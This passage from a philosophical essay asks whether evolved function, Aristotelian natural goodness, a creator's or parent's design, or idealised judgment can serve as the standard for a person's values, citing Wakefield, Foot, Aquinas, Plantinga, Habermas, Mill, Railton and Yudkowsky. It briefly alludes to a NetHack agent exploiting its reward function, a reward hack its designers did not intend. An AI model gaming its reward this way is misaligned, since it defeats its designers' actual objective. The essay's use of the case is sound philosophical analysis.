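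They are right that getting what we want can be bad for us, but their argument needs a standard of what is good for us, and they don't name one. They think that even addicts would be better off if the world forgot how to make fentanyl. "Better off" can't mean happier at the time, and it doesn't seem to mean fitter. One of their tables lists modern activities that feel bad but are good for "evolutionary fitness", such as going to college and having a colonoscopy. Yet women who spend longer in education tend to have fewer children, and most people who have a colonoscopy are past having children. These activities belong in the table only if "good" has its ordinary sense of healthy or prosperous. A defender of welfare economics could also reply that most addicts want to be free of the drug. If so, the problem is a conflict among the addict's own wants, which anyone could notice without knowing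 how those wants evolved.

### Evolved function as a standard in medicine

In medicine, evolution does seem to supply an authoritative standard. Hearts evolved to pump blood, and a person whose heart pumps badly has good reason to see a doctor. The best-known account of this kind is the *harmful dysfunction* analysis, which Wakefield (2014) defends against a rival in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*. In this analysis, a dysfunction occurs when a mechanism in a person fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do. A disorder is a dysfunction that also harms the person, and whether something is a harm is a value judgment.

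*Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of how psychiatrists classify disorders, illustrates the first half of the definition with reading. Two adults might be unable to read a bus timetable, one because he never went to school and the other because a brain mechanism doesn't work properly, despite years of lessons. Both miss their buses, but only the second has a disorder, because the first man's illiteracy involves no internal failure.

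In *situs inversus totalis*, the heart, liver and other organs are on the opposite side of the body from usual, and many people with the condition live well. Wakefield counts it as a dysfunction but not a disorder, because it does no harm. He says the same of harmless mutations and of healthy people who carry a disease. The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds instead that the failure of a part is enough for a disorder, whether or not it does harm, and he defends this view against Wakefield's criticisms (Boorse 2024). But Boorse also says that one can add values "to taste" to pick out the diseases that are harmful, or that insurance should cover. So neither thinks that a failure of evolved function is by itself a reason for treatment.

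This matters most when the supposed disorder concerns what a person wants. In the 1960s and early 1970s, psychiatrists argued over whether homosexuality was a mental disorder. Under Wakefield's definition, proof that it involved the failure of an evolved mechanism would not have settled the argument, because a disorder must also be harmful. Cosmides and Tooby (1999), in *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*, accept the definition as useful and observe that evolved function differs so much from what people value that many dysfunctions are beneficial.

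A leading criticism is that many abilities that people can lose through illness never evolved for anything. Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, give the examples of music and arithmetic, which they think are probably by-products of more general abilities. Neurologists regard the loss of arithmetic, *acalculia*, as a disorder. But if selection never shaped anything to do arithmetic, no evolved function has failed, and the definition would not count acalculia as a disorder. Widening the definition to cover by-products would make it too broad. Religious belief may also be a by-product, in which case an atheist whose neighbours persecute her would have a harmful dysfunction.

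Wakefield replies that the disorder lies in the mechanisms underlying the lost ability. Humans didn't evolve to read either, since writing is only about five thousand years old, but learning to read depends on evolved mechanisms for sight, speech and memory. In his view, a reading disorder is a disorder because one of these has failed, and the same could be true of acalculia. Lilienfeld and Marino had anticipated this reply and objected that the underlying mechanisms didn't evolve to do sums. That objection doesn't work if the mechanisms are also failing at whatever they did evolve to do. But an injury might take away arithmetic and leave every evolved function intact, and most people would still think that something was wrong with the patient. Lilienfeld and Marino (1999), in *Essentialism Revisited*, argue that people judge such cases by their likeness to a typical sick person, and that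 disorders have no sharp natural boundary, just as there is none between ponds and lakes.

Researchers also disagree about whether dyslexia involves a dysfunction. *Dyslexia as a Neurodevelopmental Disorder* defends the label, while granting that dysfunction is much harder to establish than harm. *Is Dyslexia a Brain Disorder?* argues that dyslexia is part of the normal variation among people and occurs when a brain is poorly suited to learning to read. It compares a child with dyslexia to a boy who can't sing in a family where everybody does. He needs extra lessons whether or not anyone tells him he has a brain defect. If so, the reason to help the child is the trouble that poor reading causes, whether or not an evolved mechanism has failed. Knowing whether one has failed may still guide what kind of help to give.

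### Swampman

"Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), a paper by Donald Davidson, contains a thought experiment that lets us separate a person's present condition from the history of selection behind it. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and writes philosophy. Davidson was interested in meaning, and argued that Swampman can't really recognise anyone because it has never met them.

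Swampman has no ancestors, so natural selection didn't shape anything in him. On Millikan's view, what a trait is for depends on what it did in the past, so Swampman's heart isn't for pumping blood.

Suppose the same accident happens to a man who shouts at his children and wishes he didn't. The copy goes home and shouts at them too. The children are just as frightened, and the copy feels just as bad about it. He seems to have the same reason to change as the original had. But if a standard got its authority from a history of selection, only the original would have had a reason to change.

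A follower of Davidson might object that the copy has no thoughts, and therefore no values that could be right or wrong, but that objection applies at most to his early days. After ten years he will have met the children, quarrelled with them and taught them to ride bicycles, and it will be hard to deny that he cares about them, even though he will still have no ancestors.

Millikan's response to the Swampman case is that a theory of biological functions is about real organisms and doesn't have to fit every imaginary one, much as a theory of water needn't cover an imaginary liquid that merely looks like water. This is a fair defence of a theory of what hearts are for, but it helps less with reasons, because the same objection can be raised about real people. Suppose biologists discovered that kindness to strangers was never favoured for its own effects, and spread only as a by-product of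 kindness to relatives. It would be very odd for a kind person to conclude from this that a stranger who had fallen on the ice no longer needed help.

### How wolves live and how people live

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson also look for a standard in human nature, but in how humans live rather than in how human traits spread. Their approach comes from Aristotle, who thought that a good human being does well what is characteristic of humans.

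It starts from a type of sentence that Thompson analysed in "The Representation of Life" (1995), such as "wolves hunt in packs". This doesn't mean that every wolf does so, and a lame wolf that hunts alone is no counterexample. It doesn't even mean that most do. "Human beings have 32 teeth", an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, is a correct description of the species although a great many adults have fewer. Sentences like these describe how a kind of creature lives, in the way that the narrator of a nature film does. Thompson calls them *natural-historical judgments*, and they allow an inference that statistics do not:

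1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. This wolf shares the kill but takes no part in the hunt.
3. Therefore, this wolf is defective in that respect.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot adds that lacking a characteristic is a defect only if the characteristic matters to the creature's way of life. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective because owls hunt at night, but a blue tit without the blue patch on its head isn't defective if the patch plays no part in how blue tits survive and breed.

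Foot then applies the same reasoning to the human will, meaning how people choose and what they treat as a reason. Humans need to rely on one another, and promises are one way they do so. A person who gives no weight to a promise therefore has a defect of will, as the owl has a defect of sight. Foot describes an explorer who had promised never to photograph his servant, a condition the servant had set for working for him. Once, while the servant was asleep, the explorer could easily have taken a photograph without being found out, but he didn't. Foot thinks he was right, because the trust people need would be worth little if others kept their promises only when they could be caught breaking them.

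This standard is much closer than fitness to what people ordinarily mean by a good life. Foot regards the inability to have children as a defect, but she doesn't conclude that choosing not to have them is wrong, since a good human life can consist of more than survival and reproduction. The standard also doesn't depend on what people now value. Humans would still need promises even if everybody stopped caring about them.

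The main objection is that human biology might justify vices as well as virtues. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill its cubs, which lets the mothers conceive again sooner. "Male lions kill their predecessors' cubs" seems to be as good a natural-historical judgment as the one about wolves, and the killing plays a part in how lions reproduce. By Foot's reasoning, a lion that spared the cubs would be defective. Few people will mind that conclusion, but humans have raided their neighbours for a very long time, and some groups may have lived by raiding. If "humans raid their weaker neighbours" is also part of the description of our species, then a gentle person is defective in the same way as the wolf that stays behind.

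Foot has part of a reply. Calling a trait an adaptation says something about the history of the species, whereas its function in Foot's sense is the part it plays in the creatures' lives now. So proof that raiding once spread genes would not show that a peaceful person has a defect. This doesn't help if raiding still plays a part in how some people live. Rosalind Hursthouse develops a further reply in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), that the most characteristic human trait is acting on what we can see to be good reasons. Humans can consider whether to raid, while lions can't consider whether to spare the cubs. If humans see that there is no good reason to raid, then raiding is a failure to live in the human way, however common it may be.

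This keeps the vices out, but it means we have to know which reasons are good before we can say how humans characteristically live, and we can't learn that from the nature film. We could rely on the description of the species much less than we did for wolves and owls. Hursthouse accepts that the description isn't morally neutral, but thinks people can still use it to examine their ethical beliefs a few at a time. That seems reasonable, though the standard depends partly on the values we would be using it to test.

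In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires the power to reason. It knows that wolves hunt in packs and need to, but it notices that it could lie in the sun and eat what the others catch, and it asks why it should join in. Repeating that wolves hunt in packs doesn't answer the question. Foot would say that for humans, seeing the force of such considerations is part of being rational, so a person who asks for a further reason to keep a promise is asking for a reason to do what reason already requires. But the wolf is asking whether reason does require it. If the wolf cares about the others, or thinks it unfair to eat their food while they take the risks, it has a reason to join the hunt, and that reason doesn't depend on whether wolves typically hunt in packs.

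## Would a creator's or a parent's purposes settle what a person should value?

If natural selection alone produced wolves, nobody intended them to hunt in packs. But many people believe that a creator intended human beings to live in a particular way, and some parents have a particular future in mind for their child. These purposes might stand behind a person's values much as an engineer's intent stands behind a reward function.

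### Christian and Islamic accounts of what people are for

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Catholic theologian, compared God to a ruler who has an idea of how the community should run. According to Aquinas Online's *Natural Law*, Aquinas concluded that God governs everything according to such an idea, which Aquinas called the *eternal law*. *Natural law* is the part of it that people can grasp through their own reason.

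In the part of his *Summa Theologiae* called *The Natural Law*, Aquinas says the first precept of natural law is to do good and avoid evil. This isn't much help on its own, so he fills it in by looking at what people naturally tend towards. Like everything else, they tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young. Because they can reason, they also want to know the truth about God and to live in society. People recognise through reason that these things are good, so they ought, for example, to protect life and avoid ignorance.

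People can still value the wrong things. Aquinas thought that passion, bad habits or a natural defect could corrupt a person's reason. His example, taken from Julius Caesar, was that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry. Christians traditionally trace such corruption to the *Fall*, the story in Genesis in which Adam and Eve disobey God. According to the doctrine, their descendants inherit a tendency to sin.

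It may seem odd that a perfect maker's creature could go wrong, especially the devil, since an angel has an excellent mind and no body to tempt it. In the *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas answers that the devil wanted his own perfection, which really was good, but treated it as the final goal instead of directing it towards God. He also wanted to rule others without anyone ruling him. Humans can fail in the same way, and they can also let bodily desires overrule their reason.

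The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives a more recent account, based on the idea of a *design plan*. *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) defines this as the way a thing is "supposed" to work, or how it works when nothing is wrong with it. *Proper Functionalism* gives the example of a heart that beats 70 times a minute. Plantinga thinks that God gave people a sense that leads them to believe in him. As the philosophy blogger exapologist (2012) summarises Plantinga's view in *What's Wrong With Plantinga's Proper Functionalism?*, sin damaged this sense and made people hostile to God's purposes. The Holy Spirit can repair the sense and remove the hostility, so that a person comes to delight in those purposes.

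Islam has no doctrine of inherited sin. Muslims believe that God created people with a *fitra*, an original nature, which the Quran mentions in its thirtieth chapter. According to a well-known saying of Muhammad, every child is born with this nature, and the parents then make the child a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian, just as animals are born whole and people then cut their ears. Muslim scholars have disagreed about what the fitra contains. Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328, thought it was a real inclination towards God that develops unless something interferes. Others thought that a newborn is merely ready to receive either belief or unbelief. On Ibn Taymiyya's view, an adult idolater has departed from his fitra, but if the fitra is merely a readiness, it is harder to see how he could have departed from it.

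The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, restates the Catholic view that the plan of a "Divine Craftsman" gives creation its order. In this view, God calls people to look after the world and develop it, and guides them to their ultimate purpose of sharing in God's own life.

### Definite content, and the difficulty of knowing it

A creator can more easily supply a purpose with definite content than natural selection can. The evolutionary history of the human taste for sweetness doesn't settle whether a sugar-free drink satisfies that taste or only seems to. A creator's intent could settle it, because he could have wanted people to get energy and not cared about sweetness, or wanted them to enjoy sweetness for its own sake. A creator who knows everything would also have foreseen the drink.

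In *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, Peter Graham objects to Plantinga's use of design plans as evidence of a designer. He describes a history of selection as a second source of purposes and plans. If that is right, we can say without bringing in God that a heart is supposed to pump. A creator's purposes could still be more definite than those that come from selection.

A creator can pass the test of independence just as easily. If God made people to live peacefully with their neighbours, the bandits Caesar described were not doing what God made them for, however content they were with banditry.

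A creator's intentions are much harder to find out. One method is to look at what the parts of the body seem to be for, as Aquinas does in his argument against sex outside marriage. He says that semen is for producing children, and that a child needs years of care and teaching, which he thinks a mother can't provide alone. He concludes that it is contrary to the human good to emit semen in a way that can't lead to a child, or in circumstances where nobody will bring the child up properly. He considers the objection that people use parts of the body for other things without doing much wrong, as when someone walks on his hands. He replies that this does little harm, whereas misusing semen prevents human beings from coming into existence, and he ranks that sin next after homicide.

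Even a reader who accepts that God designed the body could doubt this argument. Sex also keeps couples together, and a creator could have intended that as well, or mainly that. Aquinas sees nothing unnatural in sex with a woman who happens to be sterile. The body alone doesn't show which of its effects its maker cared about. We can ask the owner of a cleaning robot what it is for, but Aquinas is inferring God's purpose from the body, which is like inferring the owner's purpose from the robot's brushes.

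We may not even be able to tell from an organism whether anyone designed it. Dennett imagines a world where far-sighted engineers have secretly helped natural selection for ages. Biologists there might never find out, and every biologist Dennett consulted agreed that artificial selection leaves no reliable marks. If we sent a laying hen to biologists on Mars, they might notice that she neglects her eggs and guess that someone had bred her. But they might also mistake a barn swallow for a pet because it nests in buildings.

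Believers can reply that God has told people what he wants. That would help, but there are several scriptures, and people who accept the same one can disagree about what it requires. God's commands may also be surprising. In Genesis, he orders Abraham to kill his innocent son. Aquinas discusses this as an apparent exception to natural law and answers that God is the lord of life and death and can bring about anyone's death without injustice. Even if Aquinas is right, Abraham couldn't have worked out from the usual precepts that God wanted him to kill his son.

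The doctrine of the Fall makes the problem worse. If sin has damaged the sense by which people know God, a person whose sense is badly damaged may not notice the damage. Two believers who disagree can each say that the other's sense needs repair, and neither can check this without relying on a sense that may itself be damaged. None of this shows that there is no standard, since an engineer who died without leaving notes may still have wanted something definite.

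### Is it good because God wills it?

Even someone who knew exactly what God intended could ask why that was a reason to change their values. The classic discussion of this question is Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is certain that it is pious to prosecute his own father for the death of a labourer whom his father had left tied up in a ditch. He tells Socrates that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

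Euthyphro says that the gods love what is pious because it is pious. Socrates points out that in that case their love can't be what makes it pious. A parcel is "a carried thing" because someone is carrying it, and it would be silly to say that they carry it because it is a carried thing. Similarly, something is loved by the gods because they love it. But Euthyphro has said that they love pious things for being pious, so being pious must be something other than being loved by the gods, and he hasn't yet explained what it is.

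The modern version of the dilemma is whether kindness is good because God wills it, or God wills it because it is good. On the first view, cruelty would have been good if God had willed it, and it seems that he couldn't have had a reason for choosing kindness, since neither was better before he chose. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham seems to have accepted something close to this view, writing that theft and adultery would be right if God commanded them. On the second view, God may be an excellent guide to what is good, but the standard is whatever makes kindness good, and it would apply even if God had said nothing.

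Robert Adams, an American philosopher, tried to avoid both conclusions. In a 1973 paper, he proposed that an act is wrong if it is contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. A loving God wouldn't command cruelty for its own sake, and if God did command it, Adams thought it would not be wrong to disobey. *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) develops this into a theory of goodness. God himself is the supreme good, and other things are good because they resemble God in ways that give God reason to love them. Adams presents this as a discovery about what goodness is, like the discovery that water is H₂O, rather than as a definition of the word "good". He argues that God's nature best fits the role that goodness plays in people's lives.

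Adams's view explains why God's commands aren't arbitrary, since they come from a loving nature that God didn't choose. But why is a loving nature better than an indifferent one? If it is better only because God has it, then indifference would have been the ideal if God had been indifferent. Adams can reply that an indifferent or cruel being would be too unlike what we mean by "good" to be the standard of goodness, just as nothing quite unlike the stuff in rivers could turn out to be water. This seems a fair reply, but it means we use our ordinary judgments about goodness to decide whether a creator qualifies.

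The reply also makes it less important that God is our creator. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a speaker suggests that the world might be the first attempt of an infant deity who abandoned it in embarrassment. If such a deity made us and a perfectly loving God found us afterwards, then on Adams's theory our lives would be good to the extent that they resembled the loving God, whatever the infant deity had planned for us.

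### Purposes that are good for the creature

Natural law offers another way for a creator's purposes to have authority. Aquinas holds that we offend God only by acting against our own good. A person who fails to be what God intended therefore always has a reason to change, because the failure is bad for that person.

Aquinas's argument depends on a difference between tools and people. A tool moves only when someone uses it, and we look after it for the user's sake. People control their own actions, so Aquinas argues that God takes care of them for their own sakes, as a government does for free citizens. He compares the universe to an army, in which soldiers win the battles and grooms and armourers are there for the soldiers. Similarly, he holds that only creatures with reason can reach the universe's final goal of knowing and loving God, and that everything else exists for their sake.

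Aquinas thinks that lawmakers direct people towards the lawmaker's own goal, as a general directs an army towards victory. But in his view God's goal is God himself, and human happiness consists in being close to God, so the ruler and the ruled want the same outcome. God also needs nothing from people. The Vatican cites Saint Bonaventure, who held that God made the world to show and share his glory, which he had no need to increase.

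"Your happiness consists in knowing God" is a much better answer to "Why should I care?" than "God made you." But it isn't clear how much this answer depends on the maker's intention. When a car's manual says to use diesel, the owner has good reason to follow it because petrol would wreck the engine, whether or not the manufacturer would be disappointed. In the same way, if a person's happiness consists in knowing God, the person has a reason to seek God, and would still have that reason if a lesser angel had designed human beings.

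A follower of Aquinas could object that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, and that natures can come only from God. God would then explain why knowledge and friendship are good for us, much as natural selection may explain why sugar tastes good. But even if God is the source of these goods, our reason to value them seems to be that they are good for us. Aquinas also holds that God is what makes people happy, but that role is quite different from being their designer.

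The contented bandit is still a problem for Aquinas, because when told that banditry is bad for him, he can answer that he feels fine. Aquinas would say that the bandit wants to be happy, as everyone does, and is mistaken about what happiness is. Even if he is right, the bandit's reason to change depends partly on something the bandit already wants.

### Beings made to be eaten

Some people hope that a creator's purpose would also give human life a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* notes that some philosophers have suggested ways the human race as a whole could be meaningful without God, although one might be tempted to think that only a creator's purpose could make it so. The Blog of the APA's *Would Our Lives Be More Meaningful if the Universe Had a Purpose* (2024) points out that "meaning" can mean having a purpose or making a difference to what happens,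 and a person could have either without the other.

In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines learning that other creatures have bred the human race for its meat. We would then have a purpose, but Nagel doubts that it would make our lives meaningful to us. We wouldn't know whether the lives of those creatures had any point, and even if we did, our importance to them as food might mean nothing to us. Nagel says that religious service is supposed to be different, because believers expect to share in God's glory, whereas a chicken doesn't share in the glory of the meal it is raised for.

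Robert Nozick gives similar examples in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). God's plan might be important but our part in it trivial, such as fixing a slightly annoying leaky tap. Or our purpose might be to feed travellers passing through the galaxy on important business. Most people who hope God has a purpose for them would be disappointed to learn it was one of these.

The breeders' purposes pass the tests of definite content and independence, because what the breeders want is clear and doesn't depend on what people value. A man who gave up smoking and took up running would be spoiling his meat. The breeders would have reason to move him to a smaller pen, but he would have no reason to start smoking again.

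Nozick asked what could make God's purpose different from a hungry traveller's. *Transcending Limits* explains that he thought the answer was that God is unlimited. We can step back from any limited thing and ask what its meaning is, and then ask the same about whatever gives it meaning. These questions might stop only at an unlimited being. Whether or not this works, it relies, like Adams's theory, on what God is like and not on God's having made us.

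The same problem arises if we are living in a computer simulation. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, then we are probably in one. Its makers might be ordinary people, such as a graduate student who created us to study how traffic queues form. It would be interesting to learn this, but nobody should start driving to work to help the student's research. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers accepts that the maker of a simulation could be something like a god, with enormous power over it and knowledge of it, but he doesn't think this would make the maker worthy of worship.

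### What could make a maker's purpose binding?

Our makers' power might give us a reason to cooperate with them. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2001 that if we may be living in a simulation, we should try to be entertaining, so that whoever is watching keeps it running. This could be good advice, but a hostage has the same kind of reason to please a kidnapper, and the kidnapper's wishes don't show what the hostage should value.

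Makers have also given their creatures life, which may be a great benefit. People who eat meat sometimes defend raising animals for food on the grounds that the animals wouldn't otherwise have existed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick replies that this defence would not work for people. Once a person exists, even the person's makers may not do just anything that leaves the life worth living overall. We may owe gratitude to someone who gave us a good life, but it would be strange if gratitude required us to become cutlets. (Aquinas thought that animals do exist for human use, and that people do them no wrong by killing them. His reason was that they don't control their actions, so his argument wouldn't permit the breeders to eat us.)

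Accepting a maker's purpose gives a person a reason to pursue it, but doesn't settle whether the person should value it. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), diners meet an animal that people have bred to want to be eaten, and one diner is horrified when it recommends its own shoulder in white wine sauce. If the animal's acceptance settled the matter, any breeder could gain authority over his creatures just by breeding them to agree with him.

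This is also a difficulty for Plantinga's account of repair. When the Holy Spirit repairs a person's affections, the person comes to delight in God's purposes. An engineer can likewise retrain a model to pursue the engineer's goals. Believers will say the cases differ because God's purposes really are good and the person is recovering, like a sick man whose appetite returns. That is a reasonable answer, but it requires some reason other than the person's delight to think the purposes are good.

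So perhaps the purpose must also be worth pursuing. Suppose our makers designed us to cure a plague that is killing children in another galaxy. Anyone who could help would have a reason to do so, whoever had made them. Our design might mean that only we could help, which would matter a great deal, but it would matter just as much if we had acquired the ability by accident.

A maker's wish can count for something in itself. A woman may keep up a garden because her late mother planted it and hoped it would last, even though she herself would prefer a lawn. If God loves people and they love him, his hopes for them could count in the same way, and for a believer they might outweigh almost anything else. But this depends on the relationship. The woman has no such reason to care about the hopes of the company that built her house.

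### Inventors and users

All this assumes that designers at least decide what their creations are for, but Dennett denies that too, writing that "the inventor is just another user". Someone may try to build a new kind of alarm clock and end up with, at best, a new kind of paperweight. Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who helped invent the computer, might have disowned the word processor, but computers are still very good at word processing. People now buy old flat-irons to use as bookends, and the irons work better for that than as alternatives to modern irons.

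Dennett applies this to robots as well. The designers of a puzzling robot may have lost the blueprints, or the robot may have changed in ways they didn't foresee. Their opinion is useful evidence, but somebody who studies what the robot does in its present surroundings may understand it better. Present users can't settle what a thing is for either, since they can be wrong about what it does well, and their needs can change. If people are artefacts, as Dennett thinks, then by the same reasoning even their maker couldn't decide what they are for just by announcing it.

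Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen argue that Dennett is wrong about this. They draw on psychology and archaeology to argue that we can't say simply and precisely what an object is for without considering what its maker intended. Experiments support this as an account of how people think about everyday objects. In a 2001 study, the psychologists Adee Matan and Susan Carey told adults and six-year-olds about objects that one person had made for one purpose, such as making tea, and another person was using for a different one, such as watering flowers. Both groups mostly classified the objects by what their makers had intended.

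Vaesen and van Amerongen are probably right that a teapot's function isn't simply whatever it does best. A bad teapot is still a teapot, and it would be hard to say what was bad about it if its function were defined that way. But someone who waters the flowers with a teapot isn't making a mistake, even if everyone agrees that its maker meant it for tea. What a thing is for doesn't settle what anyone should do with it. The same is true of people, so a person could accept that God or a breeder had fixed what human beings are for and still ask whether to go along with it.

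### Children made and raised for a purpose

In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer defended the power of kings by comparing it to the authority of fathers, which he thought came from begetting their children. John Locke replied in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that fathers don't really make their children, because they don't know how to put together an eye or a heart and are seldom thinking about having a child when they beget one. Locke thought that God does know how to make people, and concluded that they are God's property and so may not destroy themselves.

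Locke's reply leaves open what would follow if parents knew how to make a child. Genetic technology has brought this closer. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. But even if parents someday assembled a daughter molecule by molecule, they wouldn't own her, and she would be as free as any other daughter to dislike the piano, even if they wanted her to play it. This suggests that making someone is not a good basis for authority over them, and that Locke didn't need to argue about who makes children.

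The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks that genetic design could harm a person even if nobody claimed to own her. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he considers parents who choose a child's genes to give her a particular talent. When she grows up and learns about this, she may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else's intentions are part of her body. Ordinary parents have plans for their children too, but they have to express them in words and actions, which a child can eventually answer and reject, as when a teenager tells her mother that she is giving up the violin. She can't argue with a decision that her parents made about her genes before she was born. Habermas also worries that the relation can never be equal or reversed, since a child cannot design her parents. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can assume that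 almost anyone would agree to that.

One reply is that nobody chooses their own genes. A girl who is gifted at music by chance has no more say over her gift than if her parents had selected it. Upbringing can be just as hard to undo, since a child can't erase her first language or the seven years of violin lessons she had before she was old enough to object. A gene for musical talent also doesn't make anyone practise, so the designed daughter can refuse to be a violinist as easily as any other child can.

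Habermas could answer that a girl with an accidental talent has no designer to disappoint. The designed daughter knows that somebody had a plan for her, and she may feel that she is letting them down or merely carrying out their wishes. That seems a real burden, and how heavy it is probably depends on how the parents behave. But it doesn't show that their plan has any authority. Habermas's objection makes sense only if it is up to her to decide what to value. If she ought to value music because her parents designed her to, she could hardly complain that they had interfered with that freedom.

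Parents have also conceived children for more specific purposes. Adam Nash was born in Colorado in 2000, after his parents had used embryo testing to find a match for his sister Molly, who had a fatal blood disease. Doctors treated her with blood from his umbilical cord, and she survived. Suppose a boy like Adam grows up and his sister needs some of his bone marrow. He has a strong reason to donate, because she is his sister and may die without the transplant. An older brother who was a match would have the same reason, although his parents had not conceived him to be a donor.

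John Stuart Mill may be the best-known case of a child whose parent raised him for a cause. His father James, a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, taught him Greek from the age of three and meant him to carry on their work of reforming society for the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The plan succeeded, and by his late teens Mill was writing and campaigning for the reforms his father wanted. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all those reforms came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and he fell into a depression that lasted for months.

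Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped Mill recover, and he came to think that his education had neglected feeling. He still believed that happiness is the test of right and wrong, but he changed his mind about what happiness involves and how people find it. His father's intentions explain why he held his original values, but he didn't treat those intentions as a reason to keep the values or to give them up.

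## Can our own idealised judgment stand behind our present values?

When Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all his father's reforms came about, he was testing his values against how he would probably respond to a situation he had never been in. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposed a similar but general test, in which the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both would choose. Later philosophers developed this into the view that a person's present values should be judged by their *idealised judgment*, meaning what they would value if they were better informed, reasoned more clearly and had time to reflect.

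Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one bite. In both cases, what people want now is a poor guide to what is good for them, and what they would want if they knew better seems a good one.

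Defenders of the view usually make a stronger claim, that the marriage would be bad for the woman *because* she wouldn't want it if she understood it. If her informed self merely noticed that the marriage was bad, the standard would be whatever made it bad, and her judgment would only be evidence. The stronger claim is a form of *subjectivism*, which holds that things are good for people because of their desires or similar attitudes.

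### Observers, advisers and extrapolated wishes

Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) proposes that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience, takes no side, has no particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid a circular definition, in which "wrong" would mean whatever someone who knew what was wrong would object to. Such an observer might judge well whether a landlord has cheated a tenant, but it is not obvious what view, if any, the observer would have on whether the tenant should learn Greek.

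In Peter Railton's theory, from the 1980s, what is good for a person is what an idealised version of that person would want them to want. This adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person's situation and makes no errors in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want himself to want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the adviser would want *for* the actual person because the two may need different things, as when a lost traveller needs a map that an adviser who knows everything does not.

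In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and conditions to be ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. The theory is subjective, since it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but Lewis denies it implies that whatever we happen to think is true. It also doesn't quite imply that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, though Lewis admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

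Yudkowsky (2004) developed a similar idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to decide what task to give a very powerful AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should work out what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should then act on the wishes that cohere. A strong and clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

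Idealising someone's judgment also involves imagining them as the person they wish to be. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is an excuse for his hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition. Fred's own wish to be a different sort of person corrects his wish to kill Steve, whereas a fact about the world, the diamond's location, corrects his choice of box.

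### "That is not what I meant"

Designers who find their agent eating yellow mold can say, "That is not what I meant." Fred could say much the same when he opens an empty box, and so could Lonnie after an hour of cramps. If a better-informed self would say it about one of our present desires, then perhaps that desire fails to match that self's judgment in the same way that a reward function fails to match the objective its designers intended.

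The parallel is close for Fred and Lonnie because each already has the aim that his choice defeats. Fred wanted the diamond before he asked for box A, and Lonnie wanted to feel better before he thought of milk. We can describe both mistakes without mentioning an ideal self. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that idealised judgment appeals to people partly because they confuse it with this familiar kind of correction, in which someone learns a better means to an end.

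The parallel is harder to apply to things people want for their own sake. Suppose a man wants to be famous, but would stop wanting it after ten years of fame. He hasn't had those ten years and probably never will. The NetHack team already had their intention when they wrote the reward function, so they could recognise the hack when they saw it. But the self who would be tired of fame did not exist when the man formed his ambition, so that self can't have intended anything by it.

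One response is to look for the missing intention in the man as he is. As Sobel reports, the philosopher Donald Hubin thinks such disappointment is a sign that the person never wanted the thing for its own sake. That is often true. The man may have wanted affection and thought fame would bring it. But people can also want something for its own sake and then stop wanting it, and it would be dogmatic to insist that they never really wanted it.

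Another response is that the ideal self doesn't have to exist, because there are already facts about what it would want. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and it may likewise be true of the man today that he would tire of fame. But a disposition isn't an intention. The same man may be disposed to crave heroin after a few doses, and nobody would say he had meant to be an addict. A defender of idealised judgment has to say which of the man's dispositions amount to better judgment and which are only ways he could change. The cleaning robot's owner doesn't have to sort dispositions this way, because the owner has an actual intention.

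### Why listen to an ideal self?

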